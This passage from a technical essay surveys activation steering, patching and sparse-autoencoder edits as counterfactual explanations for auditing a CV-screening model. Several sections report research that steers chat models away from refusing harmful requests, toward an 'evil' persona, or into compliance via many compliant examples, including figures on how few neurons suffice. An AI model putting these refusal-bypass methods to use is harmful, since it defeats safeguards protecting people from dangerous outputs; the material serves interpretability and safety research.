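The proofs treat the squared distance between the two states as a function $g(\Theta)$ of the model's weights $\Theta$. If the network uses smooth components, $g$ is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, randomly drawn weights have probability zero of making it zero. The proofs therefore only need to find one setting of the weights for which $g$ is positive. In the simplest cases, Mishra and colleagues switch off all the layers, so that each hidden state is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, and choose those vectors so that the two states differ.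 To extend their result to trained models, they rely on an earlier proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost surely give different hidden states, even after training.

This argument covers one pair of prompts. It extends to all prompts because there are only countably many of them, and a countable union of probability-zero events has probability zero. So, with probability one, no prompt produces the steered state.

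Because the theorems rely on this counting argument, they don't show that steered states are far from natural ones. Fractions are also countable, so a number chosen at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, yet there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. The theorems also apply to a steering vector a billionth of the usual length, which would have no noticeable effect on the model. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work.

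The theorems also assume exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the models in the experiments, has hidden states of 2,048 numbers, normally with 16 bits each, so a state at one position can take at most $2^{32768}$ values. Its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so beyond a length of about 1,930 tokens there are more possible prompts than states, and some prompts must share a state. Counting alone therefore can't rule out that some prompt produces a given steered state, though it doesn't show that one does. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover rounded weights, though a 4-bit version of the model gave similar experimental results.

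### Looking for the missing prompt

The experiments give some evidence about distance. Mishra and colleagues steered three small chat models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, away from refusing harmful requests and, separately, towards an "evil" persona. For each they used ten prompts and tried to recover a prompt from the hidden states. Their algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one produces the given state, keeps that token, and moves to the next position.

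With unedited states, the algorithm recovered the original prompts. With steered states, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, because even the nearest candidate token produced a state far from the steered one. When Mishra and colleagues accepted the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model gave its unsteered answer. Stronger steering did not bring the states closer to those of a different prompt.

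So the gap is larger than the vanishingly small one the theorems guarantee. But the search covers few prompts. It assumes the prompt has the same length as the original and builds it one token at a time, so at the first position it tries only as many candidates as there are tokens in the vocabulary. A longer and quite different prompt may come closer.

A second experiment allowed longer prompts. Before the harmful request, the researchers placed up to 64 examples of similar requests with compliant answers obtained by steering. With 32 or more examples, the Llama model often complied without steering, but its hidden states on the request and answer were further from the steered states than with no examples. In the other models the distance also rose, but only slightly. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the examples and the steering produce similar behaviour in different ways. They may be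 right, but plain distance counts every difference between two states, and 64 examples change much besides the model's willingness to comply. Comparing only the parts of the state that affect refusal would be more informative.

Prompts and steering can certainly have interchangeable effects on the output. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B yes-or-no questions about what it would say, after giving it up to 128 examples of answers that fit a persona such as a narcissist. They also steered it towards or away from the persona. A single formula predicted the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona:

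$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $m$ is the steering strength, $N$ is the number of examples, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data ($\alpha$ is not a steering strength in this formula). Across five personas, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting. A given amount of steering therefore has the same effect on these probabilities as a certain number of examples. Bigelow and colleagues found that this equivalence fails when the steering is too strong, and they suggest that the states then leave the region in which the model's beliefs are well defined. When the steering is weak enough for the equivalence to hold, the two results are compatible, because different hidden states can lead to the same answer. An auditor therefore can't infer from a normal-looking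 answer that the hidden state that produced it was normal.

### How patches leave the natural distribution

The second and third standards, closeness and typicality, call for measurement. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, start with a case in which the trouble is easy to see. Suppose that hidden states have two coordinates and that the states for some class fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. One natural state is at the far right, $(r, 0)$, and another at the top, $(0, r)$. A researcher copies the first coordinate of the first state into the second. The result is $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

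$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

This is about 41% further out than any natural state. Each coordinate has a value that occurs naturally, but the two values never occur together. Grant and colleagues prove that for every convex shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, some patch between two natural states produces a state outside the shape.

They then measured the effect of three kinds of intervention in language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: adding a difference of averages, passing states through a sparse autoencoder, and DAS. Their main measure was earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set would have to move to turn it into the other. For all three interventions, the edited states were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other. This was true of the sparse autoencoder even though the researchers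 hadn't changed any of its features and had only rewritten each state as a combination of them.

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this last effect in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, using a different measure that compares the means and covariances of two sets of states. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, states reconstructed by a sparse autoencoder were 1.99 away from real ones, while two samples of real states were 0.22 apart. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 6.91 and 2.60. An auditor who edits one feature and substitutes the autoencoder's whole reconstruction for the original state therefore makes a second, unintended edit. The formula given earlier for setting a feature avoids this because it changes the original state along only one direction.

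### When the distance matters

Grant and colleagues stress that distance from natural states is not always a problem. Some changes make no difference to anything downstream. If $\psi$ stands for the rest of the network and $X$ for a set of hidden states, the harmless changes are those in the behavioural null-space:

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\, v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X \,\}$$

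An edit could move Anna's hidden state far in such a direction without changing the answer. This is harmless if the auditor's claim is about the output, but it may not be if she wants to describe what happens in the layers between the edit and the output, since their activations can change even when the output does not.

The pernicious kind of divergence activates a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues construct a small network to show how this can happen with an ordinary difference of averages. Its hidden state has four numbers, which feed three units:

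- Unit 1 computes $\max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$.
- Unit 2 computes $\max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5)$.
- Unit 3 computes $\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$.

The network adds up the three results and answers A if the total is above zero, and B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The difference between the class averages is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adding it to the B states should turn them into A states.

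| Hidden state | Values | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First natural B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second natural B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

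Both edits change the answer to A. The first does so entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural state. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count the first edit as evidence for the hypothesis, although it shows nothing about how the network normally recognises A.

Such an edit can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third possible answer, C, which depends partly on a number supplied by the context. On natural states, the network answers C only when that number is above 1.25, but the first edit lowers this threshold to 0.75. A researcher who tested the edit only with numbers below 0.75 would miss the change.

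As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the edited state to the nearest point among the natural A states and their weighted averages. In the example, the answer then returns to B, which they take to confirm that the edit worked by leaving the natural region. The example doesn't fully support this, because the network doesn't classify the nearest point as A either. That point, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, is halfway between the two natural A states, and the network gives it a total of zero. The second edited state moves to the same point and also loses its effect, although it worked through unit 1, which natural A states use. A point between natural states may not be natural, so this safeguard can reject good edits along with bad ones.

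### Training patches to land among natural states

Grant and colleagues also change how DAS learns its subspace. Suppose a patch should produce a state in which one variable has the value $u$ and another the value $w$. They collect natural states from inputs that really have those values, and average them to get a target, $h_{\text{CL}}$. The counterfactual latent loss then penalises the patched state $\hat{h}$ for being far from the target or pointing in a different direction:

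$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat{h} \cdot h_{\text{CL}}}{\lVert \hat{h} \rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{CL}} \rVert}$$

Training minimises the usual DAS loss plus a multiple of this new loss. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding a small multiple of the new loss brought the patched states closer to natural ones, and the patches produced the predicted output as often as before. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on a version of the new loss alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy of 99.9%, against 99.7% with the usual loss. The new loss also gave directions that worked better on classes absent from training. Across 30 training runs, the runs with larger distances did worse on such classes.

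Here, keeping the edits plausible did not make them less effective, but the synthetic task is simple and the researchers knew which variables mattered. Grant and colleagues warn that smaller distances reduce the risk of hidden pathways but do not eliminate it. It has also not been possible to use distance to identify which successful edits worked by the wrong mechanism.

Anna's auditor could easily build such a target, because the auditor already has copies of each CV with a man's name. She can compare Anna's edited state with the states for the same CV under several men's names, and check whether the edited state differs from those states more than they differ from one another. If it does, she has reason to doubt the edit even before checking how it changed the answer.

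### Following the curve

Steering moves a hidden state in a straight line, but natural states may lie along a curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the hidden states for each answer, and the seven averages lay in order around a loop. A straight line from one day to another cuts across the middle of the loop, where there are no natural states. They instead fitted a smooth curve through the averages and moved the state along it.

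The model's answer passed through the days in order along the curve, but on the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day. The researchers added up how far the model's output probabilities strayed from those of unedited runs over the whole path, and got 0.34 for the curve and 0.93 for the straight line. Months, letters and ages gave similar ratios, with an average improvement of 2.8 times. In the reverse experiment, the researchers searched for hidden states that would make the outputs change naturally, and the resulting paths roughly followed the curve.

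Two other papers support the same conclusion. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that straight-line steering often gives predictions that don't match the intended distribution, while steering along the curve gives predictions closer to it. *Curveball Steering* (2026) uses artificial data with adjustable curvature, and reports that straight-line steering fails badly when the curvature is high, especially at greater steering strengths.

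The quality of the curve depends on the examples that define it. Days and ages have an obvious order and many intermediate values, but gender in a CV doesn't offer much of a curve to follow. Stopping halfway is still a risk, because Karvonen and Marks neutralised race and gender by setting the state to the midpoint between two groups' averages. Real CVs may or may not produce states there, and anonymised ones would be a good place to check.

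### Correcting a state after the edit

Luo and colleagues model natural states without assuming they have a particular shape. They train a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images by gradually removing noise, on a billion of a language model's hidden states. To correct a steered state, they mix it with an equal share of random noise and use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The result should be closer to the natural states the diffusion model was trained on, while keeping the steered concept.

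This improved the trade-off between effect and fluency. When they steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards an evil persona with correction, they could raise the steering strength from 2 to 3 without losing fluency, and the persona was more evident. The text was poor in both cases, with a fluency score of only 34 out of 100.

The correction can make an explanation less reliable by changing more than the intended concept, which a fluency score doesn't measure. The noise destroys some of the information in the original state, and the diffusion model replaces it with something plausible. Even with no steering, passing states through the diffusion model raised the language model's prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder. The corrected version of Anna's state may therefore differ from the original in her work history as well as her gender. Luo and colleagues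 also correct each position separately, so the states at different positions may no longer be consistent with each other.

### Imitating a prompt

A third approach takes its target from real prompts. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compare a model's hidden states on the same response with and without an instruction in the prompt, for example to be sycophantic. The instruction changes the states strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while ordinary steering pushes equally everywhere. They therefore let the strength depend on the state:

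$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\,z$$

The vector $z$ is the steering direction, and training also sets $w$ and $b$. Heyman and Vandeputte trained some versions to reproduce the hidden states the instruction causes and others only to make the instructed response likely.

They measured the error in the steered states as a fraction of the change that the instruction makes, so a value of 1 is no better than not steering. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, methods that steer a single layer scored above 1 in that layer. They moved the states, but on average not closer to those that the instruction produces. The error fell below 1 in later layers, so the network partly corrected for the edit. The best version steered every layer and aimed to match the hidden states. From layer 10 onwards, it came closer to the states under the instruction than a paraphrase of the instruction did.

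Training steering to match hidden states, rather than on the response, made it less effective for some behaviours but not others. For personas, single-layer steering trained to match states expressed the trait at least as strongly as steering trained on the response, at the same level of coherence. For instructions about format, such as how many sections to write, it was less effective in all four models. In the model with the smallest gap, single-layer steering followed 54.9% of the instructions when trained on the response and 39.0% when trained to match the states. In the model with the largest gap, the figures were 62.7% and 22.3%. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that a single direction can't reproduce what some of these instructions do to the hidden states. Steering can still produce the behaviour, but only by putting the model in states that the instruction would not produce.

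An auditor could look for the same sign in Anna's case by repeating the edit while constraining the state to stay close to those for men's CVs. If the answer still changes to "yes", an unnatural state is a less likely explanation. If it stays "no", the original edit may have depended on such a state, or the constraint may have removed a real effect of gender, just as the average of the two A states removed a real effect in Grant and colleagues' network.

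## Sparsity: how little does the edit change?

Recourse researchers want counterfactuals to change few things, partly because people have to act on them. When a model takes many inputs, a counterfactual can alter dozens of them at once. Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation via Search in Gaussian Mixture Distributed Latent Space*, point out that such advice is less intuitive and harder to follow. Nobody has to act on an edit to a hidden state, but Anna's auditor still has reason to change few things, because it's then easier to tell which one flipped the answer. If an edit changes only gender and the answer flips, gender made the difference, but if the edit also changes age and work history, any of the three could be responsible, alone or together.

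### Measuring sparsity

Let $\delta = x' - x$ be the change, with $n$ entries. Three measures of its sparsity are common:

- The *count*, $\lVert \delta \rVert_0$, is the number of entries that are not zero.
- The *L1 cost*, $\lVert \delta \rVert_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|$, adds up the sizes of the changes.
- *Hoyer sparsity* compares the L1 cost with the ordinary length of the change, $\lVert \delta \rVert_2$:

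$$H(\delta) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert \delta \rVert_1 / \lVert \delta \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

Counting the changed features treats a £1 change in income like a £10,000 change. The L1 norm accounts for size, but a tiny change to every feature can have a smaller L1 norm than a large change to one. Hoyer sparsity measures only how unevenly the change is spread across the entries. It is 1 if a single entry changes and 0 if all entries change by the same amount, and doubling the whole change doesn't affect it.

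### Small steps in a generator's latent space

In REVISE and Latent-CF, each number in the latent vector usually affects many features of the decoded record, so a small step in the latent space can change all of them a little.

In *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space*, Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023) sought changes that would raise a model's predicted price for a used car by a fixed amount. The average L1 distance between the original and changed cars was about 2.12 for both their own latent-space method and their version of Latent-CF, and about 0.015 for two methods that search the car's features directly. For house prices, the distance was about 1.7 for the latent methods, and 0.87 and 0.38 for the direct ones. The latent methods, however, produced more realistic cars and houses.

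The size of these gaps is doubtful. For one of the direct methods on car prices, Zhao and colleagues report an average length of 1.075, which is larger than the L1 norm they report. A vector's L1 norm is never smaller than its length, so the two figures must use different scales or definitions. The direction of the result is easier to believe, since REVISE also spread its changes over several attributes in the credit-card example.

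### One edit in two sets of coordinates

A loan application has natural units to count, such as income and age, but few of the numbers in a hidden state, often called neurons, have a meaning that a person could name. Researchers can describe the same state in other coordinates, and the sparsity of an edit depends on which coordinates they use.

Suppose a hidden state has four numbers, $h = (2, 0, 1, 3)$, and the steering vector is $v = (2, 2, 2, 2)$. Steering gives $h' = (4, 2, 3, 5)$, so every neuron changes. Now describe the state by how far it extends along four other directions, which are perpendicular and of length one:

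$$u_1 = \tfrac12(1,1,1,1), \quad u_2 = \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1), \quad u_3 = \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1), \quad u_4 = \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

In these coordinates, steering changes only the first number, taking the state from $(3, -1, 0, 2)$ to $(7, -1, 0, 2)$.

| Measure of the edit | Neurons | Rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 4 | 1 |
| L1 cost | 8 | 4 |
| Length | 4 | 4 |
| Hoyer sparsity | 0 | 1 |

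If the network's next step multiplies the state by a matrix $W$, the two descriptions work equally well for that step. If $Q$ is the matrix whose rows are $u_1$ to $u_4$, the rotated state is $Qh$, and a network that used $WQ^{\top}$ instead of $W$ would compute the same result from it. The choice of coordinates matters more inside a layer, where the network applies a function such as $\max(0, \cdot)$ to each number separately.

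The same rotation is possible for any steering vector, including a random one, so the claim that Anna's auditor changed "a single direction" is true but uninformative. For sparsity to support her explanation, she has to count changes in coordinates she did not choose to suit the edit.

### Neurons, features and concepts

Sparse autoencoders offer one such set of coordinates, because someone can train them before anyone thinks of the edit. Suppose that Anna's hidden state has 4,096 numbers and that erasing the "woman" direction changes all of them. The auditor runs an SAE on the state before and after the edit and finds that 23 features have changed. From the texts on which these features are active, she assigns 17 to gender, including ones for women's first names and for the word "she", and four to part-time work. She can't name the other two. These figures are invented, but the three counts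 would usually differ in this way:

| Unit | Number changed | What the number depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 4,096 | How the network happens to store its states |
| SAE features | 23 | The size, settings and random seed of the SAE |
| Named concepts | 2, plus two features without a name | Who names the features, and how finely |

People who read that gender caused the rejection will assume that the edit changed one concept, so the last row matters most for the explanation. It is also the easiest to get wrong. An auditor who never looked at the features would have reported one concept, because she had named the direction "woman". (Whether a direction means what its name suggests is the question of specificity.)

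### Thinning out a steering vector

Some steering vectors are sparser than they look, even in neurons. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) studies vectors that control whether a chat model refuses a request. Adding the vector makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model answer harmful ones. In Llama 3.2 3B, subtracting a vector computed as a difference of averages raised the share of harmful requests answered from 2% to 85% on one benchmark.

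For each number in the vector, they estimated how strongly the model's output responds to a change there, and set the numbers with a weak response to zero. The vectors kept most of their effect until very few numbers were left:

| Model | Numbers in the hidden state | Share set to zero | Numbers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 85% | about 350 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 96% | about 120 |
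| Qwen 3 8B | 4,096 | 88% | about 490 |

The difference of averages in Llama was the most extreme case. When only nine of its 3,072 numbers were kept, its success rate on another set of harmful requests fell by about 5%.

Cheng and colleagues also tried cruder ways of thinning the vector. Most of the effect remained after removing up to about 80% of the numbers, smallest first, or up to about 40% at random. They take the random-removal result as a sign that many numbers carry the refusal signal redundantly. It may also mean that the original vector was stronger than necessary, since dropping 40% of the numbers at random leaves, on average, 60% of the vector's strength in the original direction, plus some noise.

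Steering vectors for Gemma and Llama were built in three ways, two of them by training. The full vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42, but the entries left after thinning overlapped far more than chance would predict. Just 8 to 11% of the connections from the steered layer onwards was enough to recover 85% of the steering effect.

An edit to nine neurons is easier to describe than an edit to 3,072, but it may not involve fewer concepts, because each neuron can contribute to many. The thinned vector is also a different edit from the original. Cheng and colleagues selected its numbers for their effect on the output, so it keeps what affects refusal and may lose other information that the averages captured. They studied only refusal and steered each model at one layer.

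### Editing one SAE feature

Counted in features, setting a single SAE feature to zero is as sparse as an edit can be.

Some features have a clear and predictable effect. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) took the ten tokens that each feature promotes most and checked whether they form a coherent group, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed, though this share depends on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose. When they removed a feature that had passed from Gemma 2 9B or a Llama model, the score of its top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing an equally strong feature that had failed changed that token's score by only 0.02 to 0.13. Features that fail may still be useful, for instance by directing the model's attention.

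Flipping a whole decision with one feature is much harder. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), edits to selected features corrected a language model's wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in 0.189% of attempts, compared with 0.058% for random active features. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour associated with it. The paper's reasons are that several features may carry the same information and that the model may recover it from another token. As with overdetermination, if Anna still got a "no" after a gender feature was removed, that would be weak evidence that gender played no part.

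In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty with image classifiers. They moved a feature only as far as the highest or lowest activation it had on real images. Changing one feature within that range often did not flip the decision, so they also edited features in pairs. They then turned each edited state back into an image and gave it to the real classifier, which ruled out many apparent successes. For a classifier that separates fireboats from lifeboats, a simplified linear model predicted that editing one feature would flip the decision on 309 images, but only four of those flips survived the check. For a water-jet feature, which the researchers had planted as a shortcut, 92 of 444 predicted flips survived.

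SAE features are not independent coordinates. An SAE usually has far more features than the hidden state has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. If two directions have a cosine of 0.6, lowering one feature by 5 also moves the state back by 3 along the other. Even if the auditor edits only one feature, the edit also affects any part of the network that uses the other direction.

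### Whether another SAE finds the same feature

A count of features means little if a second SAE, trained on the same data with a different random seed, learns different features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, differing only in random seed, on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many features reappeared in nearly all of them, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between.

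Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which are active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. An auditor can be somewhat reassured if her edit depends on a stable feature, but the share of features that are stable varies with the SAE's settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of features were stable when the SAE used 64 at a time, 56% when it used 128, and almost none when it used 256.

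A cosine of 0.7 is also a lenient threshold for counting two features as the same. It corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so roughly half of each direction's squared length comes from a component orthogonal to the other. Edits along the two directions can therefore differ noticeably.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features together span much the same subspace in every SAE. Each SAE divides that subspace along different axes, as in the four-number example, so the same edit to the hidden state may change one feature in one SAE and two or three in another. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) reports a similar result for an image classifier, where the learned features varied across ten SAEs but suppressing the main feature for churches had a consistent effect on accuracy. Anna's auditor would do better to repeat her edit with several SAEs and report whether the answer flips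 each time than to rely on the number of features the edit changes in one SAE.

### What a feature count leaves out

SAEs don't capture the whole hidden state. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) found that several public SAEs for small Pythia language models fail to reproduce between 6% and 22% of the variance in hidden states. If part of the auditor's "woman" direction lies in this remainder, that part of her edit changes no features, so her count comes out too low.

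A one-feature edit can also spread to multiple features in the next layer. Li tested SAEs that keep only the 16 or 32 highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. When Li set one feature to zero, the next layer's SAE kept a different set of features in 74 to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left the set accounted for most of the change in activations.

Much of this spread comes from the cut-off these SAEs use. A feature just below the cut-off has an activation of zero, and a tiny rise in its score can give it a substantial activation. When an activation appeared or vanished, it typically changed about six to ten times as much as the underlying score. Li also tested two SAEs that keep every positive score, so that activations grow smoothly from zero. At least one feature still appeared or vanished in 69% of cases, but such features made up only 5% of the change.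 When Li translated the predicted activations back into hidden states, the features that appeared or vanished produced a larger change than the model's actual change. To find out whether an edit stays small downstream, the auditor should therefore measure the change in the hidden states as well as the number of features.

Even when the downstream change is small, it can differ from one input to the next. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) found that the effects of removing a feature depend heavily on context and rarely point in a single direction. A feature's average effect may therefore differ from its effect in Anna's CV.

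### The smallest edit and the clearest one

Some researchers doubt that the smallest change gives the best explanation. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) imagine a photograph of a face that a classifier places on the boundary between smiling and serious. A faint change to unrelated pixels would flip the decision, but they argue that a viewer learns more from a clear change to the mouth alone. They would rather change few meaningful features than minimise the distance from the original image.

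They accept that a change can be too large. Almost any photograph of a serious person is a valid counterfactual for a photograph of a smiling one, but the two differ in so many ways that nobody could tell which difference mattered. One of their experiments supports keeping changes sparse. They trained a classifier to judge the brightness of a square on images where the background brightness nearly always matched the square's, and it learned to rely on the background. Retraining it on their counterfactuals removed 93% of its errors, but only 69% when they dropped the steps that keep the changes sparse. Without those steps the counterfactuals were also much less varied, which may explain part of the difference.

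With hidden states, the shortest and sparsest edits can differ even in a very simple model. Suppose an edit moves Anna's state by $g$ along a gender direction and by $p$ along a perpendicular direction for part-time work, which raises the model's score for "yes" by $3g + 4p$. She needs a rise of 10.

| Edit | $g$ | $p$ | Length | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
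| Part-time work only | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Gender only | 3.33 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The shortest edit mixes both concepts because it follows the direction in which the score rises fastest. The edit with the smallest L1 norm changes part-time work. Only the gender edit tests the auditor's claim, although it is the largest of the three in both length and L1 norm. All three edits are valid, and the auditor has to decide how to choose among them when drawing conclusions.

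The auditor must also decide how far to move along the gender direction. The smallest step that flips the answer shows how close the decision was. A step equal to the usual difference between CVs with women's and men's names shows the effect of an ordinary difference in gender. If that difference is 2 in this example, the score rises by only 6 and the answer stays "no". A step of 3.33 would produce a "yes", but it would show how the model responds to an exaggerated difference.

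Changing one concept at a time works less well when the model relies on two about equally. Bender, Kunz and colleagues observed that after such an edit the unchanged concept still supports the original answer, so the decision has a roughly even chance of flipping. Editing both concepts flips it reliably but doesn't show the separate effect of each. In Anna's case, the auditor could report how much the probability of "yes" changes when she edits gender alone, part-time work alone, and both.

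## Causal consistency: does everything that depends on the edit change with it?

A counterfactual can change too little as well as too much. When an applicant's income rises, her savings usually rise too, and a counterfactual that raises only her income describes someone who spends all the extra money. A causally consistent counterfactual would also raise her savings, and building one requires knowing how income affects savings. Similarly, Anna's auditor needs to know what the model computes from gender, and in which layers.

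### Income and savings

A structural causal model consists of variables, an equation that computes each variable from its causes, and a noise term in each equation for everything the model leaves out. Suppose an applicant has an income of 40 and savings of 20, in thousands of pounds, and that savings rise by 0.3 for each unit of income:

$$\text{income} = U_1, \qquad \text{savings} = 0.3 \times \text{income} + U_2$$

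The bank's score is income plus twice savings, so she has 80 points, and she needs 96. If income and savings were independent, she would have to earn 16 more. Under the causal model, each extra unit of income also adds 0.3 to her savings and therefore 1.6 to her score, so 10 more is enough. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out the noise from the facts about her: $U_2 = 20 - 0.3 \times 40 = 8$.
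2. Raise her income to 50.
3. Recompute what depends on it. Her savings become $15 + 8 = 23$ and her score $50 + 46 = 96$.

The noise term of 8 makes this a statement about her, because another person with the same income might save more or less.

The example simplifies one from Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*. Their applicant earns $75,000, and in the nearest counterfactual with a higher salary she earns $100,000. Once the extra savings from a higher salary are counted, $85,000 is enough. Ignoring dependencies can also produce advice that doesn't work at all. A farming team might learn from a counterfactual that a rice field on higher ground would yield more, but higher ground is also colder, so moving the field may achieve nothing. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing just the features listed in a counterfactual produces that counterfactual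 only if none of them affects any other feature.

### Searching over the noise terms

Crupi, Castelnovo and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations as Interventions in Latent Space*, build the causal model into the search. Their method, CEILS, treats the decision as a function of the noise terms instead of the features. If $F$ is the causal model, which turns noise into features, and $C$ is the classifier, CEILS runs an ordinary counterfactual search on

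$$C_u(u) = C(F(u))$$

and converts the result back into features. In the savings example, the score becomes $U_1 + 2(0.3U_1 + U_2) = 1.6U_1 + 2U_2$, so the search takes the full value of extra income into account from the start. The latent space in the paper's title is the space of these noise terms. It is neither the compressed record that REVISE edits nor the classifier's hidden states.

The user has to give CEILS a graph of which features cause which. CEILS then trains a small network to predict each feature from its causes and takes the prediction error as the noise. This assumes that the graph is right, that the noise is additive, and that no unmeasured factor affects several features.

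In one artificial dataset, ignoring the dependencies between features reverses the recommended change. The outcome depends on $3X_2 - X_1$, where $X_2$ equals $X_1$ plus noise, and nobody can change $X_2$ directly. A search that holds $X_2$ fixed lowers $X_1$ to raise the score, because $X_1$ has a negative coefficient. But lowering $X_1$ by 1 also lowers $X_2$ by 1, so the score drops by 2. CEILS accounts for this dependency and raises $X_1$ instead.

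Crupi and colleagues also tested CEILS on a bank's records of about 220,000 credit applications. The credit rating matters a great deal in this dataset, and applicants can affect it only indirectly. The standard search found valid counterfactuals for 21.8% of the test cases, and the same search with CEILS found them for 81.6%. On a public dataset of German loans, CEILS made no real difference, perhaps because the features affect one another only weakly. The quality of the recommendations also depends on the causal assumptions. In one case, CEILS recommended that an applicant become a longer-standing customer of the bank without getting older, which the researchers acknowledge is impossible. This happened because they had allowed the search to change age and time as a customer separately.

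### The world's causes and the network's

Two causal structures are relevant to Anna's case. In the world, gender affects career breaks, job histories and names, which affect what a CV contains. In the network, the words of the CV affect the early layers, which affect the later layers and then the answer. The two structures can differ, since a model may ignore something that makes a good accountant or rely on something that merely tends to accompany it.

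The auditor's claim is about the model, so the network's structure determines what should change with the edit. If the model never uses gender to compute its representation of career breaks, the edit should not change that representation, even though men and women differ in how often they take breaks.

Counterfactuals that follow the world's causal structure can hide what an image classifier relies on. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, try to separate the factors that determine an image's label from "spurious" ones that only accompany it, and penalise counterfactuals that alter the spurious ones. For a traffic sign, they count the shape as spurious and the content as causal. They acknowledge that the classifier may rely on spurious factors, but argue that changing these seldom gives a meaningful explanation. Their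 method may suit someone who wants a realistic picture of a different sign, but an auditor needs to know what the classifier uses. If it recognises stop signs by their shape, a counterfactual that preserves the shape will conceal this.

The network's structure is easier to work with in one respect, because its equations are known. The edits correspond to two standard kinds of intervention. Steering is a soft intervention, which adds something to what the earlier causes produced. Erasure and patching are hard interventions, which override the earlier causes for the part of the state they replace. CEILS uses soft interventions by default, so an applicant's savings can still respond to income when the applicant also deliberately saves more.

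### A man on maternity leave

Suppose Anna's model has 32 layers, and the auditor erases the "woman" direction at every position in layer 16. The edit reaches only part of the computation:

- The prompt still contains the name Anna, and perhaps the word "she" or a women's football club.
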